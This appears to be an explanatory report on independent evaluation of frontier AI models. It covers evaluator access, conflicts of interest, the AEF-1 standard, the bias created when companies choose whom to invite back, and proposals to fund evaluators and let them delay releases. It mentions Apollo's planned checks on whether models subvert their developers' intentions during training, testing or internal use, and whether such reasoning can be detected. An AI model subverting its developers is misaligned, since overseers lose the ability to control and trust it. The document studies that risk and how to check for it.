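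Some of the outsiders' disadvantages come from the terms companies offer them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release, but received four and had to reduce the scope of its work. An industry standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Another evaluator told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice is common. A rushed report by outsiders is therefore poor evidence that insiders are better at evaluating models.

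### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedding evaluators in a company is meant to combine an insider's access with an outsider's independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to do this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

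The first arrangements for independent evaluation differ widely. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, and promised it access similar to an employee's. NPR notes that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, and that the companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

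- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- demanding tests do not provoke such subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

OpenAI gives Apollo access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and lets it talk with researchers. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that selective access falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

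The law requires little of this. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. It also reports that no law requires them, which overlooks Illinois SB 315. Official evaluators in Europe may soon have stronger rights of access. The Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, draft rules would add access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the machines it runs on, as well as every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

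### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to define an acceptable arrangement for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* records that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions and includes a checklist on access, time and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped write it, states that it tests versions as close as possible to those users will get and publishes its reports independently of the developers. Readers learned about the four days with GPT-6 Astra from SecureBio's disclosure under AEF-1.

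In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter in which more than 100 signatories ask for five things.

- **Independence:** companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.
- **Several views:** each company should embed more than one organisation and let them report disagreements.
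- **Openness:** evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to brief redaction for reasons such as security and privacy, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- **Protection:** companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, by suing them or by cutting their funding.
- **Access:** evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work can see.

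If Accenture's other work for Anthropic is significant, that arrangement fails the test of independence.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who invites them back

Some critics doubt that the Forum's own members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that pay for the evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the organisations that checked on those companies. His evidence concerns ties between organisations and people, and he says he is criticising the structure, not anyone's intentions.

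People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the checklist and finds several gaps. It covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they did so recently or have a job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so readers could learn about the discussions, but not from the answer to the checklist question.

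AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, but it only requires an evaluator to disclose ties to the developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. Panel members with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

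Evaluators wrote AEF-1, which helps explain these gaps. They chose the criteria for their own independence, a conflict of interest like the one they are supposed to prevent in AI companies. Disclosure still has some value, and outsiders can propose stricter wording, as Bak-Coleman has done.

Career ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. A commenter on Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* points out that financial regulators have the same problem, and thinks a stronger criticism is that evaluators may fear losing access to models if they speak out.

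METR acknowledges part of this pressure in a disclosure that NPR quotes, saying that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship". Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't remove this kind of pressure, since an evaluator may soften a report to secure an invitation to the next assessment.

When evaluators need a company's invitation, the company's choices can distort the evidence even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a company starts with five strict evaluators, who each report a serious problem in 60% of assessments, and five lenient ones, who do so in 20%. The company doesn't invite back anyone who reports a problem. After one round, it can expect to have two strict evaluators and four lenient ones left. After two rounds, it can expect four-fifths of the remaining evaluators to be lenient. Conflict-of-interest forms wouldn't reveal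 this bias, because it comes from whom the company invites back.

The remedy is for someone other than the company being evaluated to choose and pay the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum bring AI companies together to start a common fund that they would pay into. That would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but the companies would still need to give up control over who receives the money. A fund also can't make a company give evaluators access. Legal rights of access, like those in the draft EU rules, would help more with that, at least for official evaluators.

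### What an evaluator needs besides access

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes an important distinction. Evaluators might spend four months inside a company, read whatever they like and find nothing wrong, but this is good evidence only if they would probably have found a problem had there been one. The company could measure how often they find problems by having a third party plant known faults in the records, as the refund shop does to test its auditors. If the evaluators miss half of the planted faults, their clean report is much weaker evidence than their access suggests.

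Evaluators need control over the scope of their work. A company that chooses the questions can choose ones it expects to do well on. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. Apollo's four claims for OpenAI are precise enough for evidence to refute, which is a strength, but they all concern subversion by models. A finding in OpenAI's favour would not show that its models are safe in other ways. Evaluators should be able to add questions as they learn more, and to report which ones they had no time or permission to pursue.

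Evaluators also need the right to publish. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than the agreement that let OpenAI block some of METR's conclusions in June. However, Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

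Conversations with staff are useful only if staff feel free to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, such a dispute may make other employees more cautious. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection for evaluators and for candid conversations with staff, but not for protection for the staff.

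The letter also gives evaluators no say in whether a company releases a model. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities*, from a group that campaigns on AI risk, summarises Alfour's objection that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone is required to act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedding may achieve little if the findings have no influence on a company's decisions.

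A veto over release would give the evaluator's findings weight, but it would also make an unelected body responsible for deciding how much risk the public should bear. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back might never use its veto. Evaluators also make mistakes. In Sion and April's study, for example, the independent verifier's tests would have blocked correct programs.

A power to delay a release would avoid some of these problems. Before an assessment begins, the company and the evaluator could agree on a list of findings that would delay a release, such as a safeguard that fails its threshold, a required test that nobody ran, or access that the company promised and withheld. If one of these turns up, the release waits until a named person outside the development team either has the problem fixed or overrules the finding in writing. The evaluator may publish both the finding and the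 reply. The company still decides whether to accept the risk, but it has to respond to the evidence, and the public can see who made the decision. However, the company could end a voluntary agreement as soon as a delay became expensive, so the power needs to be backed by a contract or a law.
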